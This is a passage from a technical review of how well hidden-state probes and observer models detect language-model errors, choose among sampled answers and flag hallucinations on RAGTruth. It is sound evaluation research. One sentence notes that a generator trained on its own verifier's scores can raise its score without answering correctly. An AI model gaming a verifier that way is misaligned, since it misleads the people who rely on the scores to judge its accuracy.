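| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large reading the text | 0.770 |

The hidden-state probe predicted errors much better than token probabilities or word counts did, but only about as well as DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to predict errors from the visible text. The first 48 tokens apparently contain much of what the probe detects, though only a good enough model can find it. Qwen2.5-1.5B was barely better than chance at the same task.

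The tie between DeBERTa and the probe is uncertain because the test had only 45 errors, and it also depended on how responses with more than one final answer were labeled. When Kirin judged each response by its first final answer instead of its last, the probe scored 0.777 and DeBERTa fell to 0.523, with only 29 errors left in the test. For a second set of 1,164 harder problems, Kirin used the first answer from the start and found 59 errors. DeBERTa scored 0.701 on this set and the probe 0.683, so the two were still roughly tied with more data.

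In the second set, token probabilities and six facts about the problem, including its proof depth and the correct option, together had an AUROC of 0.681. The probe alone scored almost the same, and adding it to this baseline raised the AUROC to 0.734. The gain of 0.053 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109. It also depended on how the software divided the problems for training, with the interval excluding zero in 16 of 31 arbitrary divisions. Hidden states probably add a little to the baseline, but the experiment is too small to be sure. The baseline had an advantage because it included the correct option, which nobody using a verifier would know in advance.

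The probe detects more than a problem's difficulty, because when given two answers to the same problem, it also tended to score the correct one higher (discussed in a later section).

Kirin also tested whether the early probe helps decide which answers to withhold once the model has finished four responses to each problem. The baseline used each response's length and token probabilities, its agreement with the other three, and the facts about the problem. Adding the probe made no measurable difference on either the logic problems or GSM8K. The probe did provide some information beyond the agreement between responses. Among 1,855 logic answers that matched every other usable response to the same problem, 36 were wrong, and the probe separated these from the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.69. But with so few errors of this kind, even a real signal has little effect on which answers to withhold.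 The early probe is more useful when a system needs to decide after 48 tokens whether a response is worth finishing, before it has other responses to compare.

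## Choosing among several answers to the same question

The simplest way to choose among several answers with a verifier is best-of-N, in which the generator writes N answers to the same question and the system keeps the one the verifier rates most likely to be correct. Orgad and colleagues did this with 30 answers to each question.

Choosing between answers is also a stricter test of the verifier. All answers to one question share its topic and difficulty, so a verifier cannot rank them using cues from the question and must use something about the answers themselves to score above chance.

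The usual AUROC hardly measures how well a verifier chooses among answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each and gets every question right five times. Its 500 errors and 500 correct answers make 250,000 pairs, but only 100 × 25 = 2,500 of them, or 1%, compare two answers to the same question. A verifier that ranked all 2,500 backwards would have an AUROC only 0.01 lower than one that ranked them all correctly. The within-question AUROC avoids this problem by computing AUROC separately for each question and averaging the results.

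A high within-question score still doesn't prove that a verifier detects errors. Answers to one question differ in length and style, so a verifier may rank them well just by scoring shorter answers higher. The test also leaves out questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, since they provide no pair of right and wrong answers to compare. Self-consistent errors, which a model repeats in every sample, therefore never lower the score.

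### Knowledge that the model does not express

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use such pairs to define what a model knows. For one question and a scoring method s,

K = (number of pairs with s(right answer) > s(wrong answer)) / (number of pairs)

K is the within-question AUROC, except that ties count as failures. If a scoring method gives K = 1, the model counts as fully knowing the answer according to that method. External methods use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while internal methods can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

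In one example, the question is which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761. There were two right and four wrong candidate answers, which make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Answer probability ranked three of the pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and a probe ranked all eight. But the probe's highest score was 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers, including the two right ones.

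The full experiment covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, added the reference answer if it was missing, and had a larger model label them all. They compared a linear probe with P(True) and two versions of answer probability. The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its relative lead over the best of the other three methods averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma.

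Gekhman and colleagues chose the probe's training data to keep it from using a shortcut. In an ordinary sample of answers, most right answers come from questions the model knows and most wrong ones from questions it doesn't, so a probe can succeed by recognising which questions the model knows. The researchers instead took questions that the model answered correctly when it always chose the most likely token, and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at a high temperature.

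This may have created a different shortcut, because every right answer in the training data was the model's default answer and matched the wording of the reference, while every wrong one came from high-temperature sampling. The probe could have partly learned to separate typical answers from odd ones. This probably doesn't explain its whole lead, since answer probability should also capture much of that difference. The lead also depends on which external methods the researchers tried. Unlike the probe, none of the three learned from labelled answers, so a better one might narrow the gap.

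Most surprisingly, the probe sometimes ranked the right answer first even when the model almost never gives that answer. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of all questions, every sample was wrong but the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong candidate. The figure is 7.2% if the count includes only cases where the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

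This is some of the best evidence that a model can have the right answer without giving it. But the model had read the reference answer before the probe scored it, so the result shows recognition, as in the experiment by Orgad and colleagues. The added answers were also worded like the right answers in the training data, which may have helped the probe.

The practical gain was small. These are the average accuracies of different ways to choose an answer:

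| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.3% |
| Most likely token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most common answer | 22.0% |
| Most probable answer | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice | 44.3% |

The probe beat the model's default answer by 2.5 points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 12%. It beat the most probable answer by only 1.4 points. K weights every pair equally, but selection depends only on the top-ranked answer. A right answer that outranks 198 of 200 wrong candidates has a K of 0.99 but isn't selected, because two wrong answers rank above it.

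### High scores overall, weak ranking within questions

Xi, Zhang and colleagues report both kinds of AUROC for the same probes in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026). They sampled ten responses to each of 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets, using two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The probes were logistic regressions trained on TriviaQA, and their input was the hidden state between the model's reasoning and its answer.

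On EntityQuestions, the dataset from which Gekhman and colleagues took their questions, the probe for Qwen had an overall AUROC of 0.913. But the within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. On every dataset, the within-question AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 below the overall AUROC, and no better than counting how often each answer appeared. Choosing the response with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote.

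Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. Their design may have contributed to this. They trained on an ordinary mix of right and wrong answers, which allows the shortcut that Gekhman and colleagues tried to prevent. They also read the hidden state before the final answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer itself, although the answer has often already appeared in the reasoning. Many other verifiers are trained on a similar mix, though, so a high overall AUROC is poor evidence that a verifier can choose between answers to the same question.

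Token probabilities have the same weakness. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares four measures of how certain a model is about its tokens. For every model, the measures on average separated different questions better than they separated right and wrong answers to the same question. Part of the gap came from questions that were very easy or very hard for the model. When the comparison included only questions with both right and wrong answers, one measure's score across questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666.

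### Verifiers built for selection

Several research groups have designed hidden-state verifiers specifically to choose between solutions, mostly in mathematics. LiLaVe comes from *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025), and CLUE from a 2025 paper of that name by Liang, Li and colleagues. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, score individual steps of reasoning, and Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, train a verifier directly on comparisons between solutions. All four papers report final accuracy after selection, but only one reports ranking within a question:

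| Verifier | Hidden states used | Measure of ranking or classification | Within one question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiLaVe | Last 16 tokens, five layers | AUROC over all questions | No |
| CLUE | Change during reasoning, all layers | Accuracy over all solutions | No |
| ReProbe | Every token of a step, all layers | AUC-PR over all steps | No |
| HSRM | End of each step, last layer | AUROC for each problem | Yes |

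**LiLaVe** uses a set of decision trees to score each of 80 hidden states from a solution, then averages the scores. Piotrowski and colleagues trained it on about 5,000 solutions per benchmark from Llama 3.1 8B. On five sets of mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.78 to 0.93, compared with 0.60 to 0.79 when the model rated its own confidence. Two 8-billion-parameter verifiers that read the solution's text scored 0.73 to 0.90.

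The paper describes AUROC as directly related to success at best-of-N, but an AUROC over all questions mostly measures how well the verifier tells questions apart. In the paper's tests, best-of-N did worse than a plain majority vote once the number of samples grew. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that drawing more samples raises the chance of including a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. A weighted vote, which adds up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer, did best.

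Another of their methods makes better use of what the AUROC measures. The model writes one solution, and the system accepts it if LiLaVe scores it highly. Otherwise, the model writes more solutions and the system takes a vote. The verifier only has to identify which questions need more solutions. This method beat ordinary voting with the same number of samples over a wide range of sampling budgets.

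**CLUE** has no trained weights. For each layer l, it subtracts the hidden state at the start of the model's reasoning from the one at the end. It then compares this change, Δₗ, with the average change vₗ in solutions known to be correct:

distance = (1/L) Σ ‖Δₗ − vₗ‖

Here L is the number of layers. CLUE calculates the same distance to the average of incorrect solutions and labels a new solution correct or incorrect according to which average is closer. To rank solutions, it uses only the distance to the average of correct solutions. Liang and colleagues computed the averages from 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to competition problems.

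CLUE correctly classified 80.9% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o, which read only the final part of each solution. For the 4-billion-parameter Polaris, CLUE's accuracy was 81.1%, but 79.2% of Polaris's solutions were correct, so accepting all of them would have been almost as accurate.

The best-known result is for choosing among 64 solutions from the smaller model. A majority vote solved 56.7% of the AIME problems, and a vote among CLUE's 16 top-ranked solutions solved 70.0%. With only 30 problems, that is a difference of four. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, CLUE's top choice did worse than a majority vote for two of the three models:

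| Method on GPQA | Nemotron 1.5B | Polaris 4B | DeepSeek 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random solution | 41.9% | 55.2% | 54.9% |
| Majority vote of 64 | 44.4% | 56.6% | 61.1% |
| CLUE's top choice | 46.5% | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| Vote among CLUE's top 16 | 44.4% | 59.6% | 62.6% |
| Perfect choice | 83.8% | 88.4% | 94.9% |

For Polaris, CLUE's top choice was less accurate than a randomly chosen solution. CLUE's averages came from mathematics problems, so the test was out of distribution, but the result shows that a verifier can have useful overall accuracy and still choose badly. CLUE also helped little with two models trained only to imitate correct solutions. Liang and colleagues think that reinforcement learning, which penalises wrong answers, makes failures easier to recognise in the hidden states. The ACL version, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026), more cautiously describes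 "measurable geometric differences", where the original described a separable signature of correctness.

**ReProbe** scores a solution step by step while the model is still writing it. It passes the hidden states of all tokens in a step through a small transformer, averages the results and estimates the probability that the step is correct. Ni and colleagues trained it on about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the generator itself labelled each step, given the reference answer. A system can use the scores to compare complete solutions or, in beam search, to keep only the most promising partial solutions after each step.

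ReProbe was compared with process reward models, which are language models trained to score steps from their text. For Qwen3-8B, ReProbe's average AUC-PR for detecting wrong steps was 0.498 in mathematics, slightly below the best process reward model's 0.514. On planning and general questions, which its training data did not include, it scored 0.667 against 0.595. ReProbe has fewer than 10 million parameters, and the largest models it was compared with are about 800 times its size. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, the version presented at ICLR 2026, makes the same comparison. The AUC-PR results come from one solution per question, so they do not measure how well ReProbe ranks several solutions to the same question.

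**HSRM** learns only from comparisons within a problem. For every pair of a correct solution i and an incorrect solution j, training reduces

log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where s is the verifier's score. Adding the same amount to all scores for a problem leaves this quantity unchanged, so the verifier gains nothing from recognising hard problems. HSRM reads the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step and has about 2 million parameters. Li and Zhu trained it on 64 solutions to each problem.

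With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, different versions of HSRM had within-question AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.72. Training the same design to classify solutions one at a time gave 0.687, so HSRM's training objective helped only a little. A text-only verifier of similar size scored 0.519, but it was trained from scratch on solutions to a few hundred problems, so a pretrained language model would be a fairer comparison.

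HSRM ranked answers less accurately on the harder problems of MATH-500, with AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.66 for models that didn't use a separate thinking stage. When Qwen3-4B did use one, HSRM's AUROC was 0.672 on the whole response and 0.884 on only the part written after thinking. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states during thinking often reflect ideas the model later rejects.

Li and Zhu then used HSRM to choose among eight solutions, with four Qwen3 models and four benchmarks. It matched or beat a text verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 settings. Its lead over simple rules, such as taking the shortest or most probable solution, was much smaller. HSRM beat the best rule for each setting in 12 settings, but the median difference was only 0.5 percentage points. This comparison favours the rules, because nobody would know in advance which one works best. Still, in three settings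 the best rule was to take the shortest solution, so length can be a serious confound even among answers to the same question. Li and Zhu do not compare HSRM with a majority vote.

### Two answers to one logic problem

Kirin also tested whether the probe that reads only the first 48 tokens could rank two answers to the same logic problem. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer (95% confidence interval 64% to 83%). Ranking by token probabilities and facts about the problem was correct for 52% of pairs.

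The probe may have detected how early a response stated its final answer. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the incorrect response stated its final answer earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest. A simple word-count classifier ranked 75% of the 73 held-out pairs correctly, so the signal is also available in the visible text. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on an earlier version of the model, and neither result is distinguishable from chance.

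Kirin also used a probe on complete responses to choose one of four. On 39 problems with both right and wrong responses, it chose correctly 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only simple features, such as length and whether the response included a final answer, chose correctly 35 times. Many of the wrong responses had reached the length limit before giving an answer. When every response contained an answer, the probe chose correctly on 27 of 32 problems and the simple selector on 24, but this difference is too small to be conclusive.

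### What selection cannot fix

Suppose that 50% of a model's answers to a question are right, 30% are errors that the verifier recognises, and 20% are errors that it scores just like right answers. Best-of-N discards the recognised errors whenever it can and in effect picks at random from the rest. The chance of a right answer is therefore

accuracy = (1 − 0.3^N) × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2)

The chosen answer is right 50% of the time when the model writes one answer, 65% when it writes two and 71% when it writes four. Writing more answers never raises this above 71.4%, because the wrong answers that the verifier misses increase in proportion to the right ones.

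Voting has different limits. The next table assumes that all right answers agree, and that each group of errors consists of one repeated answer. It gives the accuracy that each method approaches as the number of samples grows:

| Right | Recognised error | Missed error | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
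| 20% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, a majority vote beats best-of-N because the right answer is the most common. In the second, the most common answer is an error that the verifier recognises, so a vote succeeds only if it is weighted by the verifier's scores. This may help explain why weighted voting did best for LiLaVe. In the third row, the error that the verifier misses is more common than the right answer, and both kinds of vote fail.

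Best-of-N accuracy can be lower than these figures because real scores are less regular. If the verifier scores even a few wrong answers higher than any right one, a larger sample is more likely to include one of them, and accuracy eventually falls. In practice, larger samples often help little. Raising the number of solutions from 8 to 64 improved HSRM's accuracy by 0 to 1.2 points on GSM8K and MATH-500. With eight solutions from Llama 3.1 8B to each MATH-500 problem, HSRM chose a correct solution for 56.8% of problems, although at least one was correct for 87.1%.

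If every sample repeats the same wrong answer, as in the last row, selection cannot help, even with a perfect verifier. It also cannot help on the questions in *Inside-Out* where the probe could recognise the right answer but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. To use that knowledge, a system would need another source of candidate answers.

Training a generator to score highly on its own verifier is riskier than using the verifier's scores to choose among answers, because the generator can learn to raise its score without answering correctly more often.

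## Whether another model's hidden states work better

Researchers can also train a verifier probe on the hidden states of a second model, called an observer, which is given either the question alone or the question and the finished answer. The labels stay the same, so the probe still predicts whether the generator's answer is wrong. An observer receives only text, so it also serves as a text-based baseline, and it is a stronger one than the word counts and small encoders used in many comparisons.

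If a probe on the observer's hidden states does worse than one on the generator's, the generator's hidden states probably contain something about how that model arrives at its answers, provided the observer understands text about as well. If the two probes do equally well, the signal is not specific to the generator, and a verifier does not need access to the generator's internals. If the observer's probe does better, the result is harder to interpret, because the observer may have different blind spots or may be a stronger model that knows more facts. Separating these explanations requires observers of different sizes and from different developers.

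An observer that reads only the question can represent how hard the question is, but not which answer the generator will give. If it also reads the answer, its hidden states can reflect whether the answer fits what the observer has learned.

### Private signals before the answer

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, studied the question-only version. They treat a hidden state as a combination of two parts:

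h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The public part of a model's hidden states contains features of the question that any model could extract, such as its topic. The private part reflects the model's own processing, such as whether it has retrieved the relevant fact from memory. Only the private part could give a model an advantage in predicting its own errors.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with three datasets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each model, the researchers trained logistic regressions to predict whether it would answer correctly. Each regression took as input the hidden state at the last token of the question, from the model itself, one of the other two models, or a text encoder of similar size.

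On the full test sets, only Gemma's own probe had a reliable lead over the best observer, and only on factual questions. Gemma's hidden states were often also the best for predicting the other models' success, so this lead may just mean that Gemma represents questions well.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a private signal. Two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. To see the effect, suppose that two models each get half the questions right and agree on 80%. The observer's hidden states show perfectly whether the observer will be right, but contain nothing about the generator. The observer fails on 80% of the questions the generator gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right. By the formula for a single feature, its probe scores

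AUROC = 1/2 + (0.80 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.80

The researchers therefore tested the probes again on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain them on these questions, because the two models' labels would then be exact opposites, and a probe could succeed by detecting the observer's own success and reversing it. The table shows the AUROC of each model's own probe minus that of the best other model's, averaged over layers. These results include a larger model, Qwen3 32B:

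| Generator | TriviaQA: all | TriviaQA: disagreement | HotpotQA: all | HotpotQA: disagreement | MATH: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On the disagreement questions, every model's own probe has a statistically significant lead on two of the three factual datasets. The leads on the third, Mintaka, are less consistent, and no model's own probe has a lead on MATH. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that a model's hidden states contain private information about whether it will recall a fact, but not about whether it will solve a mathematics problem.

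On factual questions, the model's own probe has a real but very small lead. The paper's figure of about 5% appears to measure that lead as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, not as a gain of 0.05 in AUROC. Scores on the disagreement questions are also low. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for its own probe and 0.50 for the best observer on those questions, compared with about 0.75 and 0.73 on all questions.

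The disagreement test also puts observers at a disadvantage. On these questions, the observer succeeds exactly when the generator fails, so any trace of the observer's own success in its hidden states pushes the probe toward the wrong prediction. In the invented example, the observer's AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0. The leads are evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, but they exaggerate what a verifier would gain from it, which is close to zero on an ordinary mix of questions. A deployed system also couldn't pick out the disagreement questions, because it can detect that two answers differ but not which one is right.

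The location of the private signal fits the idea that it comes from memory retrieval. The lead is near zero in early layers, appears between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the model, and then grows. In another test, the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns before giving it to the model. On the factual datasets, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance. This suggests that much of what they detect is probably the model's familiarity with the things a question mentions.

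The result for mathematics covers only what a model represents before it starts solving a problem. The probe reads the question before the model writes its solution of up to 2,048 tokens, so any mistakes in the working have not happened yet. A private signal could still arise while the model writes the solution, as Sun and colleagues' results on addition suggest.

### A second model that reads the answer

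Tan and colleagues, who studied self-consistent errors, gave an observer the answer as well as the question. They trained one probe on the generator and another on the observer, and combined their error scores:

score = (1 − λ) × generator's score + λ × observer's score

They chose the weight λ on validation data. With Qwen2.5 14B as the observer (or Llama 3.1 70B when Qwen2.5 14B had written the answers), the average AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes tested on the dataset they were trained on, and from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes tested on a different dataset. Every observer was larger than the generator, so these averages do not show whether the gains came from using a different model or a stronger one.

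A smaller comparison helps to separate the two. Tan and colleagues took Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on the science dataset SciQ, where the generator's own probe scored 0.825, and tried four observers:

| Observer | Same family as generator? | Observer alone | Both probes | Weight on observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Yes | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
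| Qwen2.5 72B | Yes | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

An observer's size matters more than its family. On their own, the two small observers score the same, and the two large ones score about 0.06 higher. When both probes contribute, replacing a small observer with a large one from the same family adds about 0.033, while replacing a Qwen observer with a Llama one of similar size adds about 0.010. The gain from changing families could come from some independent evidence, but a difference of 0.010 on one dataset and one generator could also be due to chance.

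With Qwen2.5 72B as the observer, the best weight on the generator's own probe was zero, so the generator's hidden states apparently added nothing to those of a larger model from the same family that had read the answer. Even a 3B observer came within 0.012 of the 7B generator's own probe. Even for errors that the generator repeats in every sample, most of the signal is available to a model that did not write the answer and probably knows less.

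### Errors that models share

An observer is least likely to help when it has learned the same falsehood as the generator. Developers train models on overlapping web text, so a common online misconception can end up in many models.

Tan and colleagues measured this overlap for one pair of models. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This suggests an observer could help with many of these errors, but the figure is low partly because Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large and knows more. Comparing two models of equal size would give a better estimate of how independent their errors are.

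The 80% agreement that Ashuach and colleagues found counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Two models that were each right 60% of the time and failed independently would agree on 52% of questions (0.6² + 0.4²), so 80% suggests that models tend to fail on the same questions. But an observer that would have made a different mistake may still represent the generator's answer as doubtful.

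The formula for a mix of error types gives an idea of how much shared errors matter. Suppose an observer's probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on errors the observer does not share and 0.50 on those it does. If it shares 9.6% of the generator's errors, its overall AUROC is

0.904 × 0.90 + 0.096 × 0.50 = 0.86

If it shares half of them, the AUROC falls to 0.70. The 0.50 figure is an assumption, and training on labels could raise it.

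### Checking an answer against a document

Many systems retrieve documents and have a model answer from them. Errors in these systems are usually statements that the documents do not support. An observer has the documents in its prompt, so it can check for such statements without knowing the facts, and a misconception it shares with the generator should matter less. But an answer can be faithful to a document that is wrong, so a verifier trained to check for support does not establish that an answer is true.

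Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, tested observers on RAGTruth, the collection of human-annotated responses from six models. Each observer read the documents, question and response in a single pass. The researchers averaged its hidden states over the response tokens at a layer near the middle, compressed the result to 512 numbers and applied a logistic regression. They trained on 15,090 responses and tested on 2,700.

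The probes had an AUROC of 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B as the observer and 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B. Two other observers, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, fell in between. When the researchers instead asked the observers whether any part of the response was unsupported, the AUROCs were only 0.42 to 0.73. But the probes had learned from thousands of labels what counts as unsupported, while the prompt was a single untuned question, so the gap does not prove that the observers' hidden states contain much more information than their answers show.

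LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained on the same annotations, is a fairer comparison. It scored 0.864, which is 0.030 below the best probe (95% confidence interval 0.015 to 0.045). Averaging the two methods' outputs, with slightly more weight on the probe, raised the score to 0.924.

Combining responses from different models makes the overall score look better than it is:

| Author of the response | Responses with hallucinations | Probe's AUROC |
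|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Average of the six | | 0.857 |
| All responses together | 34.9% | 0.894 |

A detector that could only identify which model wrote each response, and ranked the models by how often they hallucinate, would have an AUROC of 0.72 on the whole test set but 0.50 within a single model's responses. The average within-model AUROC of 0.857 is therefore a better guide to how well the probe judges one model's answers. Response length explains little of the probe's success, since the AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881 when Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length.

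The probe does not seem to need training examples from the generator it judges. The researchers retrained it without one of the six models and tested it on that model's responses to documents also left out of the training data. This changed the AUROC by an average of −0.003, with a range of −0.018 to +0.013 across the six models. The same probe can judge text from a closed model such as GPT-4. It requires an extra pass through the observer, which took an average of 60 milliseconds for the 3B model and 198 for the 14B one.

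Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that probes a separate model, but Tan and colleagues did so in 2025. Han, Band and colleagues also tested probes on smaller models' hidden states, using text from other models, in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025). More importantly, "Grounding Probes" includes no probe trained on the same data using a generator's own hidden states, so it shows that an observer works well on this task but not whether it works better than the generator would.

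Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, made that comparison on the harder task of finding the exact token where a hallucinated passage begins. The generator was Mistral 7B. The observer was SmolLM2, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, so greater knowledge could not explain better performance by the observer. The test responses, which also came from RAGTruth, contained 11,914 tokens, of which 57 began a hallucination.

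They trained five classifiers on each model's hidden states. In three of them, a final step called a conditional random field (CRF) discourages impossible sequences, such as a passage that continues without having begun. These are the AUC-PR scores, for which chance is 0.005:

| Classifier | Mistral 7B (generator) | SmolLM2 1.7B (observer) |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
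| Recurrent network with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Recurrent network with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The observer has the highest score, but the generator scores higher with the two simplest classifiers. All the results come from a single training run, and the two models' best scores differ by only 0.021. In a separate check on SmolLM2's own text, replacing the layers that Gupta and Buscaldi had selected with random ones raised the small neural network's AUC-PR from 0.330 to 0.380, a larger change than the observer's lead. The safest reading is that the two models do about equally well. That is still notable because the observer is a quarter of the generator's size, and it suggests that Mistral's hidden states contain little private information about where its unsupported claims begin.

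### Why results on RAGTruth conflict

Hussain and Kantarcioglu concluded in "PARALLAX" that no method works on RAGTruth. Their two main probes scored 0.46 and 0.47, although they used hidden states from Llama 3.3 70B, which is larger than any of the observer models that reached 0.88 to 0.89. Both studies used logistic regression, so the type of classifier doesn't explain the difference.

The most obvious candidate explanation is the amount of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had only 400 responses to train on, including for an inter-layer probe with 49,164 weights, while Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090. Even with the larger training set, too many weights caused problems. Without compression or a stronger penalty on large weights, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes almost memorised the training responses and scored only 0.79 to 0.85 on new ones.

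A probe's accuracy also depends on which tokens it uses. In cross-validation on 5,000 responses, averaging hidden states over the whole response gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80, while using only the second-to-last token gave 0.63 to 0.70. This could have lowered the score of the SAPLMA version in "PARALLAX", which uses the last token, but the inter-layer probe averages over the response. Using the final layer instead of a middle one lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08, but neither probe in "PARALLAX" used the final layer.

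The tasks may have differed too, but that cannot explain scores near chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their RAGTruth sample as news and question answering, and 30.6% of its responses contain hallucinations, which is close to the rate for RAGTruth without its business descriptions. Those descriptions give a detector an easy cue, but the observers' probes also scored 0.86 to 0.87 on question answering alone and 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries.

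In "Grounding Probes", even the weaker designs scored at least 0.63 if they read the response. The only one near chance, at 0.52, read the hidden state just before the response began. The hidden states and labels in "PARALLAX" may therefore have belonged to different texts. "PARALLAX" describes RAGTruth as a test in which the model responds freely, but RAGTruth's existing labels are for responses by older models. If Llama 3.3 70B wrote new responses and the researchers paired them with the old labels, no probe could do much better than chance. "PARALLAX" says only that it extracted hidden states from a prompt and a response, so the responses could have been either new ones or those of the older models.

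Training the "Grounding Probes" design on 400 of the original responses would show how much of the gap comes from the amount of data. Even without that test, the newer results contradict the claim that hidden states carry almost no signal on RAGTruth, but they do not show that a probe can judge facts without a document. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on whether answers to ordinary questions were correct, with no document in the prompt, and these scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth. They also differed from the probes trained on the document task in numerical precision and other settings, but the document-trained probes still did better with all four observers after the researchers allowed for the largest of these differences.

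### Moving a probe from one model to another

A probe trained on one model's hidden states usually fails when applied to another's, because each model arranges information in its own way. The 500th number in a Llama hidden state has no particular relation to the 500th number in a Qwen hidden state, so weights that fit one are meaningless for the other. An observer's probe avoids this problem because it always reads the same model's hidden states, regardless of where the text came from.

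Deng and colleagues measured how poorly detectors transfer to a new model family and proposed a remedy, CHORD. They used seven benchmarks and eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, training detectors on two families and testing them on the third. The inputs were always the hidden states of the model that had written the answer. Four existing types of trained detector, including SAPLMA, had average AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.52. When they kept the model fixed and changed the benchmark instead, the same types of detector scored 0.64 to 0.68, so the change of model was probably the main problem.

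CHORD looks for relations within a hidden state that might be similar in different models. It divides the hidden states from several layers and tokens into blocks and compares every block with every other by position and content. A neural network learns which of these relations are associated with errors. At each training step, the method holds out one of the training models and favours changes that also improve error detection on that model.

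A preliminary test supports the idea. For each of 5,000 answers, the researchers found the ten most similar answers according to one model's hidden states, then did the same for a second model. The two lists shared only 3% to 11% of their entries. With features built from relations between layers, tokens and blocks, the overlap rose to between 15% and 30%. Random lists would share about 0.2%.

On unseen model families, CHORD averaged 0.804, compared with 0.715 for the best method that needs no training. It scored highest on all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Its average fell to 0.708 without the learned relations and to 0.727 without the step that holds out a model.

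These results are evidence that different models represent their errors in partly similar ways, which is consistent with the small private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found. However, CHORD was trained and tested on answers from the same seven benchmarks, so it may also have learned which kinds of question are hard for every model. Deng and colleagues warn that they did not test a new model and a new benchmark together. CHORD also needs the hidden states of the model it judges, so unlike an observer, it cannot check a closed model's answers.
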